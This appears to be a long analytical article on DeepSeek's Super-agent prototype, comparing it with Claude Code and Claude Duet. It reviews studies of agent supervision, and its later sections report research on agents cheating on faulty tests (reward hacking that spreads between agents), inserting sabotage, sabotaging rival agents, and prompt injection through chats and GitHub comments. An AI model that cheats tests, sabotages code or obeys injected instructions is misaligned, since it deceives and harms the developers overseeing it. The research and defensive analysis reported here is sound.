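雷峰网 names permission control as the other clear gap in the prototype. Some of the weakness may come from the underlying software, DeepSeek Harness, which the site had tested two months earlier, in September. In that test, the strictest safety setting had no real effect, and an installed plugin could read the user's API key. This is the secret code that lets a program use a paid model on someone's account, so a thief could use it to run up charges.

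DeepSeek may have corrected both faults before it released the version that the prototype uses. If not, they matter more for an always-on agent than for one used occasionally, because a thief's calls are harder to notice among the calls the agent makes all day. The separate computer account that Rhea created protects a developer's personal files but not the key, because plugins run inside the harness and share its account. A team can limit the damage by giving the agent its own key, keeping little money on the account billed for that key, and installing as few other plugins as possible.

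### What the 3.99 yuan paid for

The earlier estimates' figure of 12 cents per task is the test's total bill for model calls, about 60 cents, divided by the five repairs. If the bill also covers at least four further tasks from the intervention trials, the average falls to about 7 cents. The prototype is cheap to run at either figure, at least with DeepSeek's models and on a program this small. On a large project, a worker would have to read much more code before changing anything.

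The bill doesn't include Rhea's time. At the earlier rate of $1 a minute, the three-minute wait for acknowledgements that never came cost $3, five times as much as all the model calls. Rhea then had to search the panel, the database and the source code for the cause, and post every request again.

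## Comparison with Claude Code and other commercial agents

Bloomberg reported, in a story carried by Deccan Chronicle, that DeepSeek had released the prototype "as it seeks to challenge Anthropic's popular Claude Code", which describes an aim rather than a test result. DeepSeek's own experiments compared Super-agent with a single session, and 雷峰网 ran the prototype alone, so neither shows how Claude Code would have done on the same tasks.

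A fair comparison would also have to separate the effect of the harness from that of the model. If Claude Code with an Anthropic model repaired more bugs than the prototype with V4-Pro, the model alone might explain the difference. DeepSeek Harness also accepts Claude models, so a tester could run the same model in both programs and attribute any difference to the harness. Without such a test, a team choosing between them has to rely on features, approval rules and costs.

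### Several tasks at once

Claude Code users can run several agents at once. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* describes subagents, and scripts that run many of them and check their results against each other. Anthropic suggests the scripts for jobs such as changing 500 files. Agent view, which is still a research preview, is closer to what DeepSeek wants. The user hands out independent tasks, and one screen shows which sessions are running, finished or waiting for an answer. According to Anthropic's *Manage multiple agents with agent view*, each session is a full conversation that keeps running after the user closes the terminal.

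Suppose Mei and Jun, the developers in the earlier example, both use agent view. Mei starts a session for the blank label, and Jun starts one for the 80-character limit. Each session moves into its own worktree, a separate copy of the project's files, before it edits anything. The two jobs run in parallel, much as they would in the prototype.

But each session reports only to the person who started it. Claude can pass messages between one user's sessions, even across machines, but not between Mei's sessions and Jun's, so one of them has to notice that both changes belong in the same function. In Super-agent, both requests go to one router, which might connect them.

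The nearest thing to a router in Claude Code is an agent team, an experimental feature that is off by default. A lead session assigns work to other sessions, which share a task list and can message each other. As DeepSeek concedes, a lead that only talks to people and hands out separate tasks already has the two-layer design, so a Claude Code user could get close to it with a prompt. The weak point is file handling, because Anthropic doesn't give team members separate worktrees and advises users to assign each member a different set of files. A user can't follow that advice for Mei's and Jun's requests because both concern the same few lines.

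### Work that starts from an event

Claude Code can also start work without a typed prompt. A routine, which Anthropic now calls a scheduled task, is a saved prompt together with the repositories and outside services it needs. It can start on a schedule, when another program calls it, or after a GitHub event. Routines run on Anthropic's machines and continue when the user's laptop is closed, according to Anthropic's *Automate work with routines*. DeepSeek's article also proposes running the agent independently of the laptop, but the prototype can't do this yet. Claude Code's local scheduled tasks also depend on the user's computer, since they start only while it is awake.

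On GitHub, Claude Code opens one session for each pull request that matches the user's filters. It sends later comments and failed tests to that session, as Anthropic's *Introducing routines in Claude Code* explains. This closely resembles direct delivery in Super-agent. If a session were following pull request 212, it would receive Tao's objection and would already contain the earlier discussion.

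Mei's remark in the group chat is harder for a routine to pick up. A team could write a small program to forward chat messages to a routine, but the team would have to build its own filtering and keep track of which session was handling what. When it introduced routines, Anthropic planned to add more event sources.

| Feature | Claude Code | Public prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel work | Subagents, background sessions, agent teams, scripts | One worker for each task |
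| Separate files | Worktrees, but not for agent teams | A directory for each task |
| What can start a task | A person, a schedule, another program, GitHub | GitHub and, optionally, Feishu |
| Later comments on a pull request | Go to that pull request's session | Go to the subscribed workers |
| The user's computer goes to sleep | Cloud tasks continue | The agent stops if it runs there |
| Who reports to people | Each background session reports to its own user | The router replies for all workers |

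Claude Code is the more complete tool on these features, especially for a developer working alone. The prototype has the advantage for a group that wants one agent in its chat and a single history of everyone's requests, which is a narrower claim than saying it rivals Claude Code as a whole.

### Where people give their approval

By default, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users approve 93% of these requests and stop paying close attention after a while. Claude Code's auto mode therefore replaces many of the requests with classifiers, models that judge whether an action is safe to allow. DeepSeek's prototype uses "auto" differently, to mean accepting work that nobody explicitly requested.

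If Mei's repair takes 20 commands and edits, and each approval prompt takes five seconds, the approvals add 100 seconds. The prototype avoids this delay by requiring no routine approvals between the initial check on who may start a task and the final merge, which is left to a person. But Claude Code's prompts let a user stop a command that would delete a shared test database, whereas someone reviewing the pull request afterwards would be too late. The prototype's safety therefore depends more on what its accounts can reach, and 雷峰网 found gaps in that area.

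### Claude Duet and other personal agents

The Anthropic product with the most similar approach may be Claude Duet, which also acts before anyone gives it a task. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) presents it as an app for professionals and small business owners. The company launched it on 21 October, ten days before DeepSeek's article, as a research preview with a waiting list for US subscribers. Duet monitors the apps a user connects, sends a short brief each morning, and otherwise writes only when something needs attention. According to 字母榜, it checks every few hours to avoid using up the subscriber's allowance too quickly.

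字母榜 also reports that Duet needs a person's approval before it sends a message, makes a payment, signs a document or deletes anything. Anthropic's announcement supports the general rule, as the company promises there that Duet checks with the user before acting on their behalf, and EconoTimes likewise reports that certain actions need approval. Anthropic also writes that its auto mode classifier approves Duet's actions, which seems to contradict this. Most likely, the classifier screens the agent's steps in general, while the user decides on the few with serious consequences.

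Super-agent needs fewer approvals because a pull request is only a proposal. If the repair is bad, Tao rejects it and the main version of the code stays unchanged. Email has no review stage between writing and sending, and a payment may be hard to reverse, so Duet's makers had to add a review stage.

Both agents risk leaking private information, because each reads from several places and writes to several others. A Super-agent router could, for example, quote a private Feishu chat in a reply on a public GitHub page. Duet never directly sees the user's passwords, and it has a separate classifier that checks messages for sensitive information. *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Duet also isolates the browser.

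网易科技 reads DeepSeek's article as a plan for a personal agent and likens it to two that have recently become popular, Meta's Muse and Grok Bot. The comparison fits the article, which suggests the design would suit a personal assistant, but not the public code, which works on one GitHub repository and can't do tasks such as booking a train. Duet can build web apps but excludes Team and Enterprise accounts for now, so it isn't yet an alternative for programming teams that use those accounts.

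### How new the design is

Most of Super-agent's parts existed before, and the team claims no new theory. For example, Anthropic was already offering routines in April, six months before DeepSeek's article.

The private system of 数字生命卡兹克, the blogger cited earlier, is further evidence. It converts every event into one format, removes duplicates, applies a file of rules and wakes an agent on a Mac mini. Claude Opus 5.5 writes most of the code, one GPT model reviews it and looks after the servers, and another operates the browser. A pipeline then reviews, tests, merges, publishes and verifies each change, usually within two or three minutes. The blogger gets a card in Feishu only when there is a decision to make, such as whether to delete data, stop a service, spend money or message outsiders.

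This goes further than DeepSeek's prototype in that changes reach users without a person merging them. The blogger's list of decisions also closely resembles the one 字母榜 gives for Duet. The DeepSeek team predicted that other builders of always-on agents would reach similar designs, and these systems are consistent with that prediction. They also make it harder to credit DeepSeek with the basic idea.

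DeepSeek's contribution is mostly in how it combines the parts. A Claude Code routine ties a session to one pull request, whereas a Super-agent worker can follow a task from a chat to GitHub and share either discussion with other workers. The router lets a whole group ask questions in one place and see the same replies. DeepSeek also switched off direct delivery to see what it contributed, and published the result and working code. This may be more useful than a new theory to an engineer who wants to build such a system.

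### What open code changes

The MIT licence lets a team read, change and run the prototype on its own machines, so users could patch the fault that lost GitHub issues without waiting for DeepSeek. Anthropic's customers can report a fault in a cloud routine, but only Anthropic can repair it.

Open code leaves some of the work to users, though. A team has to find out about a patch, judge whether it is safe, and reapply it if an update overwrites it. Publishing the code also doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked it for security holes. Anthropic hired an outside firm to attack Duet and pays people who find weaknesses. A team that installs the prototype should ask whether anyone has tested it in similar ways.

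Users can probably choose other models too, since the prototype runs on DeepSeek Harness. Amplifying's index lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Moonshot AI and Z.ai among the harness's supported providers. But several of the prototype's rules exist only in prompts, and another model may follow them better or worse. In Claude Code's parallel modes, by contrast, every worker is a Claude session, although a user can give Claude access to other tools.

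The harness also accepts custom providers, so a company could run a model with downloadable weights on its own servers and keep its code in-house. If it hosted only the harness, every call to the model would still send parts of the code to the model's provider.

### What the agents cost to run

The harness is free, and the user pays for the model. The recorded programming sessions cited earlier give a realistic task size of about 6 million input tokens. If 98% of them come from the cache, the input costs the following at DeepSeek's August prices for its flash model and at vLLM's listed prices for Anthropic's Opus 5:

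| Input | DeepSeek flash | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 new tokens | $0.017 | $0.60 |
| 5.88 million cached tokens | $0.016 | $2.94 |
| Total | $0.033 | $3.54 |

Opus 5 costs about 107 times as much here. The table leaves out output tokens, and both companies' prices may have changed. Anthropic has since released Opus 5.5. A team that follows DeepSeek's advice would use a stronger model than flash for its workers, which would narrow the gap.

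Many Claude Code users don't pay by the token. Anthropic includes cloud scheduled tasks in its subscriptions, from Pro to Enterprise, so one more task costs nothing extra until the subscriber reaches a usage limit. Subscribers reach that limit sooner if they run several sessions at once.

The price of the model also matters less if a better one saves people's time. Suppose a rejected repair costs a developer ten minutes of review and explanation, at $1 a minute. Opus 5 is then worth the extra $3.50 per task if it prevents one rejection in roughly every three tasks. On five small bugs like those in 雷峰网's test, where the cheaper models made no mistakes, Opus 5 would have had no rejections to prevent. On a difficult change, avoiding one failure could save enough money to pay for dozens of tasks. If the prototype accepts Claude models, a team could keep DeepSeek's flash model as the router, which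 makes many simple decisions, and pay for Claude only in the workers.

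## What studies of supervision, agent teams and security show

The Harness team assumes that human attention limits how many agents a person can use, that separate workers do better than a single session, and that an agent can safely read what people write in chats and on GitHub. Researchers have tested similar ideas on robots, other programming agents and teams of language models, but not on Super-agent.

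### How many agents one person can supervise

Robotics researchers met this problem more than twenty years ago, when they wanted one person to direct several search robots. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call the number of robots that a person can operate at once the "fan-out". It depends on the neglect time, which is how long a robot keeps working acceptably when nobody attends to it, and on the interaction time a person then needs to get it going again:

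fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

If each agent works unattended for 12 minutes and then needs 4 minutes of attention, one developer can supervise 12 ÷ 4 + 1 = 4 agents, the same result as the earlier calculation. The developer spends minutes 0 to 4 on agent A, then four minutes each on B, C and D. At minute 16, A has been alone for 12 minutes and needs attention again. The "+ 1" is the agent the developer is dealing with while the other three work.

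In their 2004 paper *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead divide a robot's activity time by the interaction time. Activity time includes only the minutes in which the robot makes progress. A programming agent that has stopped to ask a question makes no progress while the developer reads it, so the result is 12 ÷ 4 = 3. The two answers are compatible, because the developer has four sessions open and three of them are working at any moment.

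In practice the number may be lower. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots alone until they got stuck, but found that people stepped in much sooner. Some saw a robot heading for a dead end, and others didn't trust it with a long journey. They also expected interaction time to grow with the number of robots, because a person has more of them to check and more situations to remember. If each interaction takes 3 minutes plus 15 seconds for every agent supervised, one person can still handle four agents with a neglect time of 12 minutes. If better models doubled the neglect time to 24 minutes, the simple formula would give seven agents, but the person could handle only about six.

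Olsen and Wood split interaction time into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling its situation, deciding what it should do, and giving the command. Super-agent's router can take over the choosing and much of the recalling, but people still have to judge each repair.

The simulated robots stopped when they hit an obstacle, so anyone could see that they needed help, but a Super-agent worker that has misunderstood its task can go on producing plausible code. Olsen and Goodrich point out that the formula also favours slow robots, because a robot that moves at half speed can be left alone for longer. The number of agents a team has running therefore doesn't measure how much work gets done.

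### Developers who run several agents

Interviews with programmers fit the Harness team's observation about three to five sessions fairly well. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at a research organisation who regularly ran several programming agents at once. Eight of them usually ran three sessions, and most ran between two and four. Their individual maximums ranged from three to eight, except for one person who described handing small, isolated problems to 20 cloud sessions. The researchers had recruited heavy users, so typical developers may run fewer.

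The same researchers built a tool that plans which tasks depend on each other, keeps a log of each session and shows on one screen which agents need an answer. Sixteen developers did short programming tasks with and without it. With the tool, they completed tasks at a 63% higher rate and supervised one more agent on average at the busiest moment. They also reported that tracking sessions and switching between them took less effort. This supports DeepSeek's view that software can raise the limit by taking over some of the coordination.

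But the developers did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong. Long and colleagues conclude that supervisors need to be able to return easily to the details of the work. Their tool kept every session visible, whereas Super-agent hides the sessions behind the router. Super-agent might reduce tracking effort even more, but a developer who sees only the router's reports has less information for judging a repair.

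Supervising agents involves more than watching them. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with agents on their own projects, then examined discussions on Reddit. Developers kept supervision manageable by putting more effort into planning, giving some of the checking to other agents, and saving repeated advice for reuse. Super-agent's written policies are an example of reusable advice. But its unprompted repairs begin before any person has planned the work, so disagreements about the approach, like Tao's, appear only at review.

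Reading speed also limits how many agents a developer can review. Long and colleagues cite figures showing that agents write 140 to 200 lines of meaningful code a minute, while a focused person reads 20 to 40. At 30 lines a minute, a developer can read 120 lines in 4 minutes. If each worker delivers 300 lines, reading them all takes 10 minutes, and the fan-out falls to 12 ÷ 10 + 1 = 2.2. To keep four agents busy, the developer has to skip more than half of the code.

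Developers do seem to skip a lot when they review agents' code. In a study of more than 100 developers, also cited by Long and colleagues, 94% failed to notice sabotage that an agent had inserted into their code. Minimal review accounted for 67% of the failures, plausible cover stories for 22%, and trust built up through routine use for 11%. The study shows that review can be weak, but its figures don't compare small and large amounts of output, so they can't show that care declines as output grows. The reading speeds make a decline likely unless developers slow their agents down or ask for smaller changes.

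### Whether several agents beat one

The objection to subagents mentioned earlier comes from Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026), which appeared nine days before DeepSeek's article. It recommends merging routers, planners and specialist subagents into one main loop. The single agent starts with short descriptions of its tools and "skills" (packages of instructions for particular kinds of work) and loads the full versions only when needed. In comparisons at several businesses, such an agent frequently produced better results than a set of subagents, often at lower cost and in less time. One customer found it about twice as fast. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German trade report, notes that Anthropic does not name these customers. Without details of their tasks, it is hard to tell how far the results apply to programming.

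字母榜 replies that a router does not plan within tasks, which answers much of Anthropic's article well. Anthropic mainly criticises businesses that give every department its own subagent, so that one customer's question may pass from the invoice subagent to shipping and then to returns. A Super-agent worker, by contrast, is a general programmer with a complete task. Anthropic still recommends subagents for parallel tasks that need fresh context windows, which is most of what Super-agent's workers do.

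Two of Anthropic's objections still apply to a router. Details get lost when one agent passes information to another, and an agent that has seen the results of earlier tasks can use them in later ones. Both objections matter most when requests concern the same code, as Mei's and Jun's did. A team could check how common that is by counting how often two open requests touch the same file.

A single agent also usually uses fewer tokens. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, systems with several agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens on equivalent tasks, because the agents duplicate context, exchange messages and write summaries. But tasks in the restaurant test cost 12 cents each, so the possible saving is too small to decide whether to use one agent or several.

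Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments that distinguish independent work from overlapping work. In one, 45 agents with a shared forum searched open-source projects for security faults. They found 266 using 27 million tokens, while agents working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. However, roughly half of the faults the larger group found were outside the folders where the separate agents had been told to look. Inside those folders, both methods found about the same number per token. Agents that search for separate faults seem to lose little by working alone, which suits Super-agent's design.

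Agents had much more trouble building one computer game together. As the number of agents rose from 10 to 80, they merged a smaller share of their pull requests, and the drop was steep for the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a lot of shared code. DeepSeek expects workers to resolve conflicts in pull requests, and these results suggest that some models can do this far better than others. The experiment used only Anthropic's models, so a team using DeepSeek's V4-Pro would need to test that model separately.

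A router has a clearer advantage when people give contradictory instructions. Anthropic told three agents to convert the same program into three different languages, without telling them about one another. With every model tested, the agents soon treated the others as opponents and sabotaged their work. Nearly all runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, but in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 the conflict ended by force or was never resolved. If Mei and Jun made incompatible requests, both would go through Super-agent's router, which could ask which one the team wanted before starting any work. This only works if the router recognises the contradiction, which three unconnected sessions would have no way to do.

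### When nobody checks the whole program

People in a group sometimes fail to act because each expects someone else to do it. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for it in teams of Claude models. A manager agent divided a program into eight parts and gave each to a different programmer agent. The finished program had to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and a missed case was fatal.

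The researchers set two incompatible goals: to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend at most $1,000 per patient. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them costs at least 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. A program that stays within $1,000 per patient can treat only 14 patients, so it misses at least half of the cases. The finished program therefore shows which goal the agents sacrificed.

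Teams sacrificed more safety than a single agent running the same model. The share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower in teams for Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. A good result on one task, or from a more capable model, therefore doesn't guarantee a good result on the next task.

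Agents in the sepsis teams ran the complete program, noticed the harm or tried to fix it less often than the single agent did. Accounting for these three behaviours reduced the single agent's average advantage from 24 points to 4. On the recommender, they consistently explained the advantage only for Opus 4.7.

Group chats and mutual code reviews did not reliably close the gap. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer agent responsible for the whole program's safety, let it change any file, and have the manager write a safety specification for everyone. Even then, the Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points behind on the recommender.

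Super-agent should have less of this problem within a task, because one worker handles the whole repair and can run the complete program, but it could still occur between tasks. Suppose the first worker makes the program reject names that consist only of spaces, as Tao asked, and the second cuts labels to 80 characters. A document whose name begins with 80 spaces and ends with "Report" passes the first check, and then the limit removes the only visible word. The label is blank again, although both workers' tests pass. Neither worker was responsible for how the two changes work together, and the router has not read the code.

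Telling workers to report such concerns to the router may not be enough. Srinivasan and colleagues tried a similar rule, which required programmers to report safety concerns to the manager, and it did not close the gap on the sepsis task. Super-agent would come closer to the remedy that worked if, after each merge, it started a worker whose only job was to test the whole program, and let that worker propose changes anywhere.

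### Cheating that spreads between agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how agents pick up cheating from each other. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. They could submit the correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer for that test, which the instructions forbade. The 17 experiments covered 20,111 agents, most of them running the model gpt-5.6-luna.

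Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. Even when an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated. Results also depended heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

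Giving each task a fresh session should lessen this effect. In one experiment, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Super-agent's workers resemble the fresh agents because they begin each new task without the previous worker's conversation.

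However, the workers share a repository. If a reviewer merges a cheat, it becomes part of the code that later workers read, and the merge signals approval. Workers that subscribe to the same pull request can see each other's code before it is merged. Cheating can also spread without labels that mark work as accepted or rejected. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, which had no such labels, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But those neighbours were all working on the same problem, and a worker that finds an old cheat while doing a different task has less reason to copy it.

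Isolation can also keep useful warnings from spreading. When an honest agent warned the others in a team chat about a faulty test, the share that cheated fell from nearly two-thirds to about a fifth. The warning had to come early, because 82% still cheated if the cheat had already been accepted in the record. Under DeepSeek's "silently reproduce and fix" policy, a worker that cannot find a proper repair says nothing, so it might not report a faulty test it discovered. Having workers report faulty tests even when they have no repair would be a simple improvement. Vaid also suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, which is how Rhea checked the repairs to the restaurant program.

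Neither study included a DeepSeek model. The studies are good evidence that both problems can occur, but a team can't use them to estimate how often its own workers would ignore a fault or copy a cheat.

### Malicious instructions in ordinary messages

An agent that reads chats and GitHub comments can come across instructions from people who have no right to give it any. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is possible because a language model receives the developers' rules, Mei's request and a stranger's comment as parts of one text. Unlike an ordinary program, which can store a customer's name without treating it as a command, a model has to infer from wording and context which parts to follow, and it sometimes gets this wrong.

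Super-agent is more exposed to attack than a session that a developer starts by hand. It reads messages from many people, works for long periods without supervision, and may act on remarks that nobody addressed to it. A simple rule such as "follow only direct requests from your user" would block many attacks, but it would stop the agent from investigating Mei's bug report on its own.

An experiment in Anthropic's August article measured a related weakness. An agent had to choose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have found the liar by comparing them. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. The liar supplied false facts rather than commands, so these percentages don't measure how often prompt injection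 succeeds against programming agents. They are still a reason to question DeepSeek's advice to use a lighter model for the router, which reads messages from everyone.

An always-on agent also gives attackers many chances. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of malicious messages succeed. If the agent reads 200 of them and each succeeds or fails independently, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. When a developer publishes an attack success rate, a team should check whether it refers to one attempt or many.

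The usual safeguards each cover a different part of the risk:

| Safeguard | What it can prevent | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted senders | Strangers starting tasks | Harmful text that a worker reads during a permitted task |
| Limited permissions | Damage to systems the agent cannot reach | Misuse of the access that the task needs |
| Human review before merging | Harmful code entering the main version, if the reviewer notices it | Anything the worker does before the review |

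A sender list also fails if an attacker takes over a listed person's account, or if a listed person innocently pastes in text from elsewhere. Limited permissions are more dependable because they still apply when the model is fooled. A worker that repairs a label doesn't need the passwords for the company's servers, and without access to them, no message can make it reveal them. This is why the gaps that 雷峰网 found in the prototype's permissions matter.

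Review is a weaker safeguard than it appears. In the sabotage study that Long and colleagues cite, 56% of developers accepted malicious code even when a monitoring program had explicitly warned them. If two reviewers each had that failure rate and judged independently, both would accept the code about 31% of the time (0.56²). The rate would probably be higher in practice, because the second reviewer may be less careful after seeing the first one's approval.

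Separate workers help contain an attack. A malicious instruction in one worker's history doesn't automatically enter another's, and each worker's session ends with its task. But the router's session is permanent, so a misleading message could remain in its history and influence how it assigns work weeks later. A team could occasionally restart the router from a summary that a person has checked, but the router would lose some of the memory that makes Super-agent feel like one continuous agent.
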